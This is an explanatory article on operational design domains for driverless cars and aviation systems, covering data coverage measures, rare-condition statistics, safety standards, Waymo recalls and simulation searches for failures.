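# Adversarial and targeted data collection for covering an operational design domain and its hazardous regions

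## The operational design domain and why data must cover it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which developers intend an automated system to work. For a driverless car, these include the roads, weather, traffic, time of day and speed. Many automated systems now learn part of their behaviour from data, and they can fail in conditions that their data barely contain. Recording ordinary use does little to fill this gap, because the most dangerous conditions are often among the rarest. Developers therefore also use targeted and adversarial collection. In targeted collection, they choose rare or dangerous conditions in advance and gather examples of them. In adversarial collection, they look for cases where a particular system fails, either by searching a simulator, reviewing operational records or asking people to make it fail.

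### What the domain includes

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from the car industry. SAE International, an engineering society, defined it in J3016, which also sets out the levels of driving automation. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, reproduces the definition of an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". A note mentions environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. J3016 is a recommended practice and has no legal force of its own. The latest edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

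If developers limit a driverless car to one city, to dry or wet roads and to speeds of up to 70 km/h, then snow and a motorway at 100 km/h lie outside its ODD. A wet street at three in the morning lies inside, because the developers set no limit on the time of day. Read literally, the ODD also includes thick smoke on the road from a burning building, which the developers probably never thought about. Hawkins, in *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, guidance for the car industry, warns that if the description omits an important condition, the people who assess safety may never consider it. He recommends starting with a coarse description and adding detail wherever the vehicle turns out to be sensitive to it, since a description that lists everything soon becomes unmanageable.

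Aviation adopted the term but uses it more narrowly. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) calls the full set of foreseeable operating conditions of a product its operational domain. It reserves "operational design domain" for the portion that engineers allocate to one component, such as a learned model that works only during take-off. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency makes the same distinction in its concept paper on machine learning. A component's ODD may therefore need parameters that nobody would list for the whole aircraft, such as the contrast of a camera image or the blur that vibration causes. The difference matters little for data collection, because in both uses the ODD defines the conditions under which someone has committed to the product or component working.

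An ODD differs from a scenario, which is a sequence of situations in which the system and other actors move and respond to one another. "Wet roads, up to 70 km/h" describes part of an ODD. In an example of a scenario, a van overtakes a cyclist on a wet street, the cyclist swerves round a pothole, and the car behind has to brake. The city car's ODD allows an endless number of scenarios, but it does constrain which ones can occur. ASAM, a standards organisation for vehicle simulation and testing, gives the example of a motorway system for dry conditions only, whose developers can spend much less effort on cyclists than the developers of an urban shuttle.

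A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a condition in the ODD is not one in itself. A wet road, for example, becomes a hazard when the car misjudges its grip and slides into a crossing. The operational distribution is how often each condition occurs in real use. Two cities could adopt identical ODDs and have quite different operational distributions if it rains on 150 days a year in one and on 15 in the other. However, Hawkins reports a proposal by the safety researchers Koopman and Fratrik that an ODD should also describe the expected distribution of its elements, including rare ones such as toll booths and police traffic stops.

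The expected harm from using a system is the sum of p(x) × f(x) × h(x) over all conditions x in the ODD, where p(x) is the share of real use that takes place in x, as given by the operational distribution, f(x) is the probability that the system fails there, and h(x) is the harm that a failure would do. A hazardous region is a part of the ODD in which f or h is much larger than elsewhere. Because f depends on the system, the hazardous regions can change when the system does. Low sun may be hazardous for a car that steers by cameras but harmless for one that relies on radar, and a software update can remove one hazardous region and create another.

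### Data in place of a specification

In conventional engineering, someone writes down what the system must do, so a reviewer can notice that the requirements don't mention wet roads and ask for an addition. With machine learning, as Kaakai and colleagues put it, the intended behaviour comes from data by statistical inference, and no one specifies or programs it directly. For the city car, the closest thing to a written rule about what a pedestrian looks like in heavy rain is the set of labelled images of pedestrians in heavy rain. If there are only a dozen, the rule is vague, but the detector still returns an answer in heavy rain, and nothing in the finished software identifies the gap.

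Data coverage is therefore a matter of safety as well as quality. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) uses the ODD as the framework for selecting, collecting and preparing data. A gap in the data is then like a missing requirement in ordinary software, but harder to see.

Average accuracy will not reveal a failure confined to a rare condition. Suppose the city car's pedestrian detector is right in 99.9% of ordinary frames (single camera images) but wrong in every frame of one condition, which makes up 1 frame in 100,000. Its overall accuracy is then 99.899% instead of 99.900%, and no one would stop a release over that difference. A test set of 10,000 random frames would most likely include no frames of that condition, so the failure would not affect the measured accuracy.

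Developers who lack data for part of an ODD can collect more or shrink the domain. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off function with an ODD that runs from standstill to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train on, so the engineers restrict the learned model to altitudes of zero and above and leave the rest to other parts of the system. Hawkins similarly advises that car developers may need to restrict their defined operating conditions further if they cannot demonstrate safety within them. This approach is honest and often inexpensive, but it depends on the system detecting when it has left its domain. Restrictions can also make a product less commercially useful, as with a city taxi that is not allowed to drive in rain.

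Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so if the product in the take-off example was meant for them too, the stated limit was wrong, and operation will bring in data that the designers never planned for. Kaakai and colleagues also describe a subtler case, which they call novelty data: data that lie inside the ODD according to the listed parameters but would lie outside it if the list were complete. For the city car, an example is smoke that blocks the cameras while the car is driving at 40 km/h on a dry road in the right city. Collecting more data along the listed parameters would have revealed this case only by luck.

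### The arithmetic of rarity

A condition that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 frames will appear about 100 times in 10 million random frames. For a condition with probability p, the chance that N independent frames all miss it is (1 − p) to the power N, or roughly e to the power −Np, so a developer needs about 3/p frames for a 95% chance of at least one example. A learned system learns very little from one example, so the last column of the table gives the number of random frames that would yield 1,000.

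| How often the condition occurs | Expected examples in 10 million frames | Frames for a 95% chance of one example | Frames for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 300,000 | 100 million |
| 1 in 100 million (1 in 100,000 together with an independent 1 in 1,000) | 0.1 | 300 million | 100 billion |
| 1 in 10 billion (two independent conditions, each 1 in 100,000) | 0.001 | 30 billion | 10 trillion |

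Combinations of conditions make an operational design domain hard to cover. If 100 billion frames must be recorded to capture 1,000 useful ones, a single car recording ten frames a second would have to drive continuously for more than 300 years. A large fleet could shorten that, but somebody would still have to find the 1,000 useful frames and label them.

The multiplication assumes that the two conditions are independent, but often they are not. Rain and umbrellas occur together far more often than the product of their frequencies, and other pairs almost never do. The lower rows are therefore guesses for any real pair, and they can be too high or too low by a large factor.

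Frames are not independent either, so it makes more sense to count encounters. Treating frames as independent always overstates how well the dataset covers a condition. At ten frames a second, a ten-second encounter fills 100 frames, so the "100 examples" of a 1-in-100,000 condition may all come from a single encounter with one pedestrian on one street on one afternoon. Ten million frames come to about 280 hours of driving, and if such encounters occur on average once in that time, the chance of recording none is about 37%.

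The same number 3 appears in testing. Suppose a system goes through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives p of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3. This is the upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 4.7 million trials.

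This bound holds only if the trials are independent draws from the operational distribution and the system stays the same throughout. A developer who releases new software every month cannot combine trials from different months without an argument that the changes did not affect the relevant behaviour.

Even a valid bound limits only the average failure rate. Suppose the city car always crashes in a condition that comes up on 1 trip in 10 million. The chance of 3 million trips without a crash from this cause is about 74%, and the conclusion that the failure rate is below one in a million would be true. Yet a fleet that makes 100 million trips a year would crash about ten times a year, each time in the same way. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm and the alternatives, but the developer would want to know about it, and random testing on this scale will usually not find it.

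### Representative data and complete data

A dataset is representative if it contains conditions in the proportions in which they occur in use. It is complete if it includes every relevant part of the ODD, however rare in use. These are different properties, though people often confuse them, and in a dataset of practical size they conflict.

Suppose the developers of the city car divide its ODD into 500 conditions and want 1,000 frames of each. If they seek out every condition, they need 500,000 frames. If they keep the natural proportions instead, the rarest condition determines the size of the dataset. They need 100 million frames if that condition appears in 1 of every 100,000 frames, and 100 billion if it appears in 1 of every 100 million. Almost all of these frames show ordinary driving that the system already handles well.

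The smaller dataset has its own defect. Each condition now makes up 0.2% of the frames, so the 1-in-100,000 condition is 200 times as common as on the street. If the detector fails in a fifth of such frames, the condition adds 0.04 percentage points to the failure rate measured on the balanced data and only 0.0002 percentage points to the failure rate in use. The balanced figure is no estimate of anything a passenger will experience. (Statisticians can correct it with importance weights, provided that they know the true proportions.)

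EASA's concept paper gives advice on representativeness and completeness that can conflict. For representativeness, EASA wants developers to sample data independently and "according to the right distribution". For completeness, it describes a check in which developers project the data onto a two- or three-dimensional plot and expect the points to fill it evenly. If they see a dense cluster, they should thin it out or bring the rest up to a similar density. But the right distribution may itself contain dense clusters, because most driving is uneventful and similar. Evening out the density completely would then make the data unrepresentative.

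A single dataset can sometimes serve both purposes. The two conflict because examples are expensive to collect, so the tension fades when examples cost almost nothing. EASA allows for one such case, the surrogate model, which is a learned stand-in for a slower physical simulation. Its developers can generate as much data as they want from the simulation, and the test set may consist entirely of generated data. A function with two or three parameters is also easy to cover. The city car is much harder to cover because its input is a camera image and the street is full of people who behave unpredictably.

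Training and testing such a system require different data. Training data must include enough examples of every condition for the system to learn from, but the designer can choose the proportions and include far more smoke than the car would meet on any street. Estimating the failure rate in use requires a representative sample. Testing whether the car copes with smoke requires many independent encounters with smoke, and only these count toward n in the 3/n bound. To claim fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 such encounters, testers need about 3,000 of them without a failure. If smoke appears in 1 in 100,000 cases, collecting that many at random would take about 300 million independent cases.

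The test data must also stay out of training. EASA calls for separate training, validation and test sets, where developers use the validation set to compare versions of a model during training. For safety-related applications, it requires that the test set share no data point with the other two. EASA also warns that if a poor test result leads developers to change the data or the training, the test set may no longer be valid and they may need a new one.

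### Known and unknown hazards

The car industry's main standard on this kind of failure is ISO 21448, a voluntary international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers danger that arises without any broken part. For example, the camera and computer work, and the software does what its developers built it to do, but the car still fails to detect the pedestrian. The 2022 edition sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. This gives four areas, filled here with examples for the city car.

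| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car follows a bus along a wet street at 40 km/h, as in hundreds of earlier tests | Low sun on a wet road dazzles the front camera, and the engineers are working on a remedy |
| Unknown | A carnival float blocks one lane; nobody has tested this, but the car would pass it safely | Smoke hides a pedestrian, and nobody has thought of testing for smoke |

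The aim is to make both hazardous areas, known and unknown, small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. Developers deal with a known hazardous scenario by improving the system or restricting the ODD. They must first discover an unknown one, which is the purpose of targeted and adversarial collection. Discovery alone does not reduce the risk, but it makes the scenario known so that developers can start to address it.

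The size of the unknown hazardous area is hard to establish, but random testing can help estimate it. If n independent trials from real use produce no failure of a kind that the developers had not already recorded, then with 95% confidence such failures occur in fewer than about 3 of every n trials. A deliberate search supports no such estimate, because the searchers chose where to look and may have missed failures elsewhere. However, a search can reach a condition that occurs once in 100 million trips, which random driving will hardly ever do. Doing more of one method therefore does not make up for omitting the other.

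### What law, standards and guidance require

The European Union's AI Act is the text with the most legal weight. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Neither representativeness nor completeness is therefore an absolute requirement. The data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which the system will work.

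The obligation is not yet in force, and for cars and aircraft it will mostly come through sector legislation. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, applicable since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as biometrics and critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028. For motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail, the Act limits its own direct application and leaves it to each sector's legislation to adopt the requirements. In 2028, the maker of the city car will therefore have to comply with whatever requirements vehicle law has adopted from Article 10 by then, rather than with Article 10 itself.

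Aviation is further along, as EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the chapter of the Act that contains Article 10. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had published this first proposal in November 2025 and taken comments until March 2026, but had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation.

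For road vehicles there is also ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, first published in December 2024. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full international standard, and compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. ISO's summary of the draft lists data quality and completeness among the subjects covered, alongside architecture, testing and the evidence for a safety argument. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, build a procedure around ISO/PAS 8800. They analyse a dataset's shortcomings as they would any other cause of hazards, and their procedure covers data collection, labelling, curation and maintenance.

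The University of York's *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, which is guidance without legal force, recommends that training data be sufficiently representative of the system's operating environment and scenarios, and that developers have assurance that the data sufficiently cover all operating scenarios. The second recommendation cannot be met literally, because the number of scenarios is unlimited. Developers can follow it only once someone has divided the scenarios into a finite number of kinds, and what counts as sufficient then depends heavily on that division.

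The most explicit requirement is objective DM-08 in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, which EASA published as guidance in March 2024. EASA (2026) invited comments on a proposed Issue 03 until 12 August 2026. Under DM-08, applicants must confirm that the ODD and the datasets were appropriate. They must also reassess the ODD itself and verify that the test data cover every part of it and are as complete and representative as necessary. A separate robustness objective calls for test cases from outside the ODD and for adversarial test cases, which are not derived from any requirement but may disrupt the component's behaviour. EASA suggests that developers could retrain the model with adversarial inputs added to the data.

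DM-08 does not quantify the necessary level of completeness. EASA explains that developers seldom have reliable information about how the relevant phenomena are distributed across the ODD. They therefore have to assess completeness case by case, combining several methods and, in most cases, relying heavily on expert judgement.

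## Measuring how much of the domain the data cover

To measure what share of the ODD a dataset covers, developers must first divide the ODD into a finite number of parts and decide which parts matter. This is harder than counting the conditions in the dataset. EASA's objective DM-08 leaves both steps to the applicant, and engineers have proposed quite different ways of doing them.

### Counting filled bins

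Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center give an unusually explicit procedure for measuring coverage in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They describe an ODD with a list of parameters, divide each parameter's range into intervals called bins, and check whether the data include every combination of bins that matters. Combinations multiply so fast that the first three of the five steps mainly reduce their number.

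Engineers first group parameters that describe nearly the same thing. The developers of the city car might merge the type and intensity of precipitation into one parameter with a few levels. This reduces the number of combinations, but it could put freezing drizzle in the same level as an ordinary light shower, although the car is far more likely to skid in the drizzle. Stefani and colleagues therefore want engineers to check each grouping, for example by temporarily splitting the levels again to see whether new dangerous behaviour appears.

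Next, the engineers work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another. Some dependencies are exact. For example, the date, time and place determine the height of the sun, so low sun at midnight in Rome is impossible. Other dependencies, such as the link between rain and heavy traffic, appear only as statistical patterns in past records.

In the third step, the engineers remove combinations. They can safely remove any that an exact dependency proves impossible. A statistical dependency shows only that a combination is improbable, and Stefani and colleagues would remove it only with the certification authority's consent. An authority has good reason to hesitate, because a filter for improbable combinations will also remove rare hazardous ones. Engineers may also remove combinations that can occur but pose no danger.

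Only then do they choose the bins, making them narrower where a small change in a parameter matters more for safety. A combination of bins counts as covered if at least one data point falls in it. Coverage is then

r = (required combinations that contain at least one data point) ÷ (all required combinations),

where the required combinations are those left after the removals. Stefani and colleagues accept only r = 1 as sufficient. If r is lower, a program lists the empty combinations, and the engineers turn them into new scenarios, run those and count again. For anyone planning data collection, the list is more useful than r itself.

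### The VerticalCAS case

Stefani and colleagues tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system under development that advises pilots on climbing and descending when another aircraft comes too close. Five variables describe an encounter.

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
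| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to the closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine possible values | 9 | 1 |
| **Combinations** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

The team gave two variables, the other aircraft's vertical rate and the previous advisory, a single bin each. The vertical rate never changes because the other aircraft always flies level in the simulated encounters. The previous advisory keeps the system's advice steady from one moment to the next, and the team did not consider it part of an encounter's geometry.

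Two rules then removed 60.2% of the remaining 192,000 combinations. The first limits the altitude difference, keeping an encounter only if the aircraft could still come dangerously close in the time left. A pilot can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, and the team counts a vertical gap of less than 100 feet as a near collision. With t minutes left before the closest approach, the rule therefore keeps altitude differences of up to 100 + 3,200t feet, capped at the ODD's limit of 1,500 feet. At ten seconds, the limit is about 633 feet, and at about 26 seconds or more, the rule keeps the whole range. The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

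This left 76,416 required combinations. The data came from the group's earlier simulations and had 1.97 million rows, enough for about ten in each of the original 192,000 combinations if spread evenly. The rows fell into only 6,455 combinations, or 3.36%. They filled 2,001 of the required combinations, or 2.62%. Coverage was lower for the required combinations because the rules had removed about 60% of all combinations but more than two thirds of the filled ones. Low coverage is unsurprising, since nobody had designed the simulations for it, but a developer who knew only the number of rows would probably have guessed a much higher figure.

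Stefani and colleagues overstate their method when they claim that it cuts the space by roughly 60% while preserving all safety-relevant combinations. The ODD in the table allows the other aircraft to climb or descend too. If it does, the two can close a gap twice as fast, so the whole altitude range matters from about 13 seconds instead of 26. The far larger cut, from 55 million combinations to 192,000, came from how the team set up its simulations and chose what to test. The data fill at most about 0.1% of the original 55 million combinations (6,455 times the nine possible previous advisories).

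The rule about aircraft moving apart is also less reliable than the altitude limit. The altitude limit allows for any climb or descent the pilot could make in the time left, while the rule assumes that the pilot will carry on as before. But the purpose of VerticalCAS is to change what the pilot does. If a pilot is descending away from an aircraft above and a faulty network advises a climb, the error occurs in a combination that the rule excludes. The rule also has the larger effect, since by symmetry it removes half of the 192,000 combinations, while the altitude limit alone would remove about a fifth.

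### Pairs of conditions instead of full combinations

VerticalCAS has only five variables. A modest description of a city street would have ten parameters with five values each, which gives 5 to the power 10, or 9,765,625, full combinations. Combinatorial coverage, or t-way coverage, is a requirement from software testing that is weaker than covering all of them. It requires every combination of values of any t parameters to appear somewhere in the data, regardless of the values of the other parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so t = 2 requires only 1,125 pairs of values.

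| Parameters taken together (t) | Combinations of values to cover |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 |
| 3 | 15,000 |
| 4 | 131,250 |
| 10 (all) | 9,765,625 |

The amount of data needed falls even faster, because each recording has a value for all ten parameters and so contains 45 pairs. Covering all 1,125 pairs takes at least 25 recordings, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough.

t-way coverage needs fewer recordings because it assumes that a failure needs only a few conditions to coincide. Take three conditions with two values each: the road is wet or dry, it is night or day, and a cyclist is present or absent. Four recordings cover every pair of values, giving 100% pairwise coverage: a wet night without a cyclist, a wet day with one, a dry night with one and a dry day without one. None of them contains a cyclist on a wet road at night. If the car's cameras can handle headlights reflected from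 a wet road, and can handle a cyclist in the dark, but not both together, these recordings will not reveal the failure. Raising t to 3 would catch this case, but could still miss failures that need four conditions. t-way coverage also does not account for the order of events, which can decide whether a scenario is dangerous.

EASA and Collins Aerospace proposed a related check in a 2023 report on the ForMuLA project. As Stefani and colleagues describe it, engineers divide a component's ODD into subspaces and check that each contains enough examples. This is a better standard than requiring only one data point in each. But the report's case study applied it only to a table of mission patterns against operating environments, and the engineers judged the result by eye. The report does not specify how finely to divide the ODD.

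ForMuLA also relies on methods such as Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into as many intervals as there are samples and draws one sample from each. This spreads the samples evenly along each parameter but leaves many combinations of parameter values to chance. Stefani and colleagues object that such sampling gives coverage only on average, whereas EASA's wording suggests that coverage must be complete.

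### Hulls, densities and domains derived from data

Bins cut a continuous range at arbitrary points, so some researchers prefer to treat the data as a cloud of points and measure its shape. The simplest shape is the convex hull, the smallest one without dents or holes that contains every point. Suppose the city car's recordings include fast driving in clear air, slow driving in clear air and slow driving in fog. On a plot of speed against fog, the hull is a triangle that includes fairly fast driving in fairly thick fog, which nobody has recorded. The points can also all lie near the hull's edge, leaving the middle empty, and the hull is hard to compute when there are many parameters.

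Another approach draws a sphere of fixed radius around every data point and counts the space inside the spheres as covered. The result depends heavily on the radius, and coverage can exceed 100% because spheres near the boundary of the ODD extend beyond it. Stefani and colleagues report that Hirschle and colleagues compared these methods in 2024 and preferred kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. A low total marks a region with little data. This method works better with many parameters and shows gaps in the interior, though engineers still have to choose the width of the bumps, much as they would choose the size of the bins.

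The same mathematics can produce the ODD itself. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from the difficulty that experts cannot always write down how the conditions of a complex system relate to one another. They place a bump αᵢ on each recorded condition, with height 1 at the centre and falling towards 0 with distance, and combine the bumps into a single degree of membership:

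α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

A condition one bump-width from each of two recordings gets 0.61 from each and 0.85 in total. If α(x) reaches a threshold, x belongs to the ODD. Christensen and colleagues use held-out recordings to set the threshold so that the ODD wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of valid conditions. If they also have examples known to lie outside the ODD, they shrink the nearby bumps until all of them fall well below the threshold. They merge near-duplicate recordings first, so driving down the same street a thousand times does not enlarge the domain.

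An ODD of this kind follows curved and irregular boundaries much better than a hull does, and the same data always give the same result. But it cannot be used to find gaps in the data it came from, because the boundary runs around the recordings and they therefore cover it almost by construction. If the city car's developers never recorded snow, snow lies outside the derived ODD. That is a fair description of what the car has experienced, but the developers still need a separate statement of where they intend the car to drive, so that they can compare the data with it.

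### Estimating what remains unseen

Unlike these measures, the Good-Turing estimate shows how much of real use falls into the gaps. Developers sort n independent observations from real use into kinds and count the kinds that occurred exactly once. That count divided by n estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind they have not yet seen.

The number of kinds seen exactly once in n observations, divided by n, is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the last observation was of a kind not seen in the n − 1 before it. If kind k has probability p_k, that probability is the sum of p_k × (1 − p_k)^(n−1) over all kinds. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the sum of n × p_k × (1 − p_k)^(n−1), which is n times as large. When n is large, the next observation has almost the same probability of being of a new kind.

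Suppose the developers of the city car sort 10,000 independent encounters into 1,200 kinds, 60 of which appear only once. The estimated share of future encounters that will be of an unseen kind is 60/10,000, or 0.6%. If the developers' description of the ODD allows 40,000 kinds, the data contain only 3% of them, but those kinds make up about 99.4% of real encounters. The 3% figure matters more to someone worried about rare disasters, because the remaining 0.6% of encounters could contain most of the danger.

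The Good-Turing estimate easily goes wrong if the observations aren't independent. If the developers counted frames instead of encounters, almost every kind would appear many times, and the estimate would drop to nearly zero. The same happens if they seek out rare conditions until they have plenty of each, so the estimate works for random recordings of ordinary use but not for targeted data. It also depends on how the developers define their categories. An encounter with smoke on a dry road at 40 km/h will not count as new if the categories cover only road surface and speed.

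### What a filled bin is worth

A data point in a bin shows that the data include those conditions, but not that the system behaves correctly in them. Stefani and colleagues concede this and cite a model by the software researcher Jeffrey Voas. In that model, a test exposes a fault only if the program executes the faulty part, the execution corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches an observable output. Filling a bin achieves only the first of these steps.

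Even a correct output is little evidence about the rest of the bin. One VerticalCAS combination spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical rate and one second, and a network could give good advice at one point in it and bad advice at another. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 229 million independent trials in total, all without a failure, to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of the 76,416 combinations. They might run that many in a fast simulator but could not in real aircraft, which is one reason they also search for failures inside regions already counted as covered.

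The score also depends on the size of the bins. A merged bin counts as covered if any part of it was covered before, so merging neighbouring bins can raise coverage but never lower it. Merging the VerticalCAS bins in pairs along all three remaining variables would turn 192,000 combinations into 24,000. The same 1.97 million rows would then cover between 3.4% and 27% of them, depending on how the filled combinations cluster, and a single bin for everything would give 100%. A team that has to reach 100% before a deadline therefore has a reason to choose wide bins, and outsiders should give its score little weight unless it fixed the bins beforehand and can defend them. Stefani and colleagues give a physical reason for their altitude bins, which are slightly smaller than the height of an Airbus A320.

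Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the computer safety conference SAFECOMP, object to the parameters themselves. They argue that people describe a domain by what they find important or difficult, such as fog, rain and road layout, while a neural network receives only arrays of numbers. Conditions that are hard for a driver may not be hard for the network, and vice versa. As an example, they show street art on a building that the object detector YOLOv5 identified as a bus. Every parameter people would use to describe that scene could lie well inside a well-covered region. They write that more data and a tighter ODD will at best "plug a few more holes" and may give developers false confidence.

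Ryan and McDermid would instead have engineers probe the trained network to find out where it works, translate the result into terms that a safety analyst can use, and build monitors for the gaps. They would collect more data and retrain only if a gap is dangerous and there is no better way to deal with it. The translation is the difficult step, because what a network responds to may have no name in any human language. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible their proposal is, and they report no experiment. Deriving the ODD from data, as Christensen and colleagues do, doesn't answer the objection either, since their method still depends on parameters that people chose and doesn't examine how the network responds.

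Ryan and McDermid's most serious example also fits the conventional approach better than they suggest. In 2018 an automated test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The car had repeatedly changed its classification of her and lost track of her path each time. The network interpreted the scene strangely, but anyone could list "a person pushing a bicycle" as a condition and collect data for it. Street art that looks like a bus supports their argument much better, because almost nobody would have listed it.

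Stefani and colleagues reply to such objections that coverage is necessary for safety but not sufficient. They accept that inputs which look similar to people may be far apart inside a network, and vice versa, and they want engineers to measure coverage of the network's internal representation as well. But coverage is necessary only for a claim of safety that rests on data, since a system may behave well in conditions that nobody has tried. (A mathematical proof could replace the data, but such proofs are difficult for large networks.) Coverage is therefore more useful for exposing a weak safety argument than for supporting a strong one. A figure of 2.62% is enough to reject a claim that the tests were complete, but even 100% would leave most of the work of showing that the system is safe.

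### Collecting more data or narrowing the domain

Developers can usually deal with a gap faster by narrowing the ODD than by collecting data. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, narrowed its ODD repeatedly in 2026 through recalls. These recalls were formal defect reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and Waymo, which owns the cars, changes them itself.

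On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the cars' "approved scope of operation", excluding further conditions in which they were more likely to meet a flooded road with faster traffic. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems. NHTSA acknowledged it on 11 May in a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), which noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

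More pictures of floods might not have prevented this, because the car recognised the water but responded to it wrongly. A dataset with plenty of correctly labelled floods would have looked well covered. The restriction also had to be much broader than the hazard, because Waymo can't know in advance exactly which roads will flood. It excluded the times and places where flooding was more likely, and presumably many passable roads with them.

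Freeway construction zones show what can happen when a developer widens the ODD again. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software in the May events had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events and recalled 3,871 driving systems in June. This time it had a remedy, which it began installing on 16 June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car down when it might be in one. On 25 June Waymo began to return to the freeways, "including areas with construction",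 as Gizmodo quoted it.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites new recall documents showing that Waymo's cars were involved in eleven more incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, noting that the latest incidents had followed an earlier restriction and corrective action (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then took its robotaxis off freeways in its other markets. On 19 November it filed another recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers.

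Thirteen incidents before the June software and eleven after it do not show whether the software helped. The fleet had grown in the meantime, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that Waymo had expanded its California service area in August, so the cars may have passed many more construction zones. The later incidents do show that the gap remained when Waymo let the cars back in. "Freeway construction zone" is also a very wide bin that includes closed ramps with signs, lanes marked off by cones and much else. A remedy can work for some of these and not for others.

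Engadget points out that without freeways a robotaxi may need different routes, and that the length and cost of rides could change. But a company can still collect data in the parts of the domain it has excluded from its driverless service. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and at the end of November it was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes.

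## Searching simulations for hazardous conditions

A dataset can cover every required combination of conditions and still lack a sequence of events in which the system fails. Developers can search for such sequences in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody and an encounter takes less time than on the road. This search is a form of adversarial collection. Engineers call the system they are trying to make fail the system under test.

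### The search loop

Most search programs repeat four steps. The program chooses disturbances, which are variables in the simulated world that the system under test does not control, such as the wind, a pedestrian's steps or sensor noise. It runs the system in the simulator with those disturbances, scores how close the run came to a failure, and uses the score to choose the next disturbances. For example, if a pedestrian who walked slightly faster passed a metre closer to the car, the program tries one who walks even faster.

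Random sampling does not use the score. It draws each run from the operational distribution regardless of earlier results, so a near miss has no more influence on later runs than a miss by 50 metres. Finding a rare failure therefore takes as many random runs as it would take encounters on the road.

Grid search tries values at regular intervals, which works for two or three parameters but becomes impractical with many more. A pedestrian who chooses between two movements at each of 50 time steps has 2 to the power 50 possible walks, or about a million billion. A coarse grid can also miss the most likely collision. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They described each start by five numbers: two for the pedestrian's position, one for the car's position and one for the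 speed of each. They split each range in two, which gave 32 cells, then ran a separate search from the centre of each cell and compared the results with a single search that could start anywhere. The most likely collision they found did not start from any of the 32 centres.

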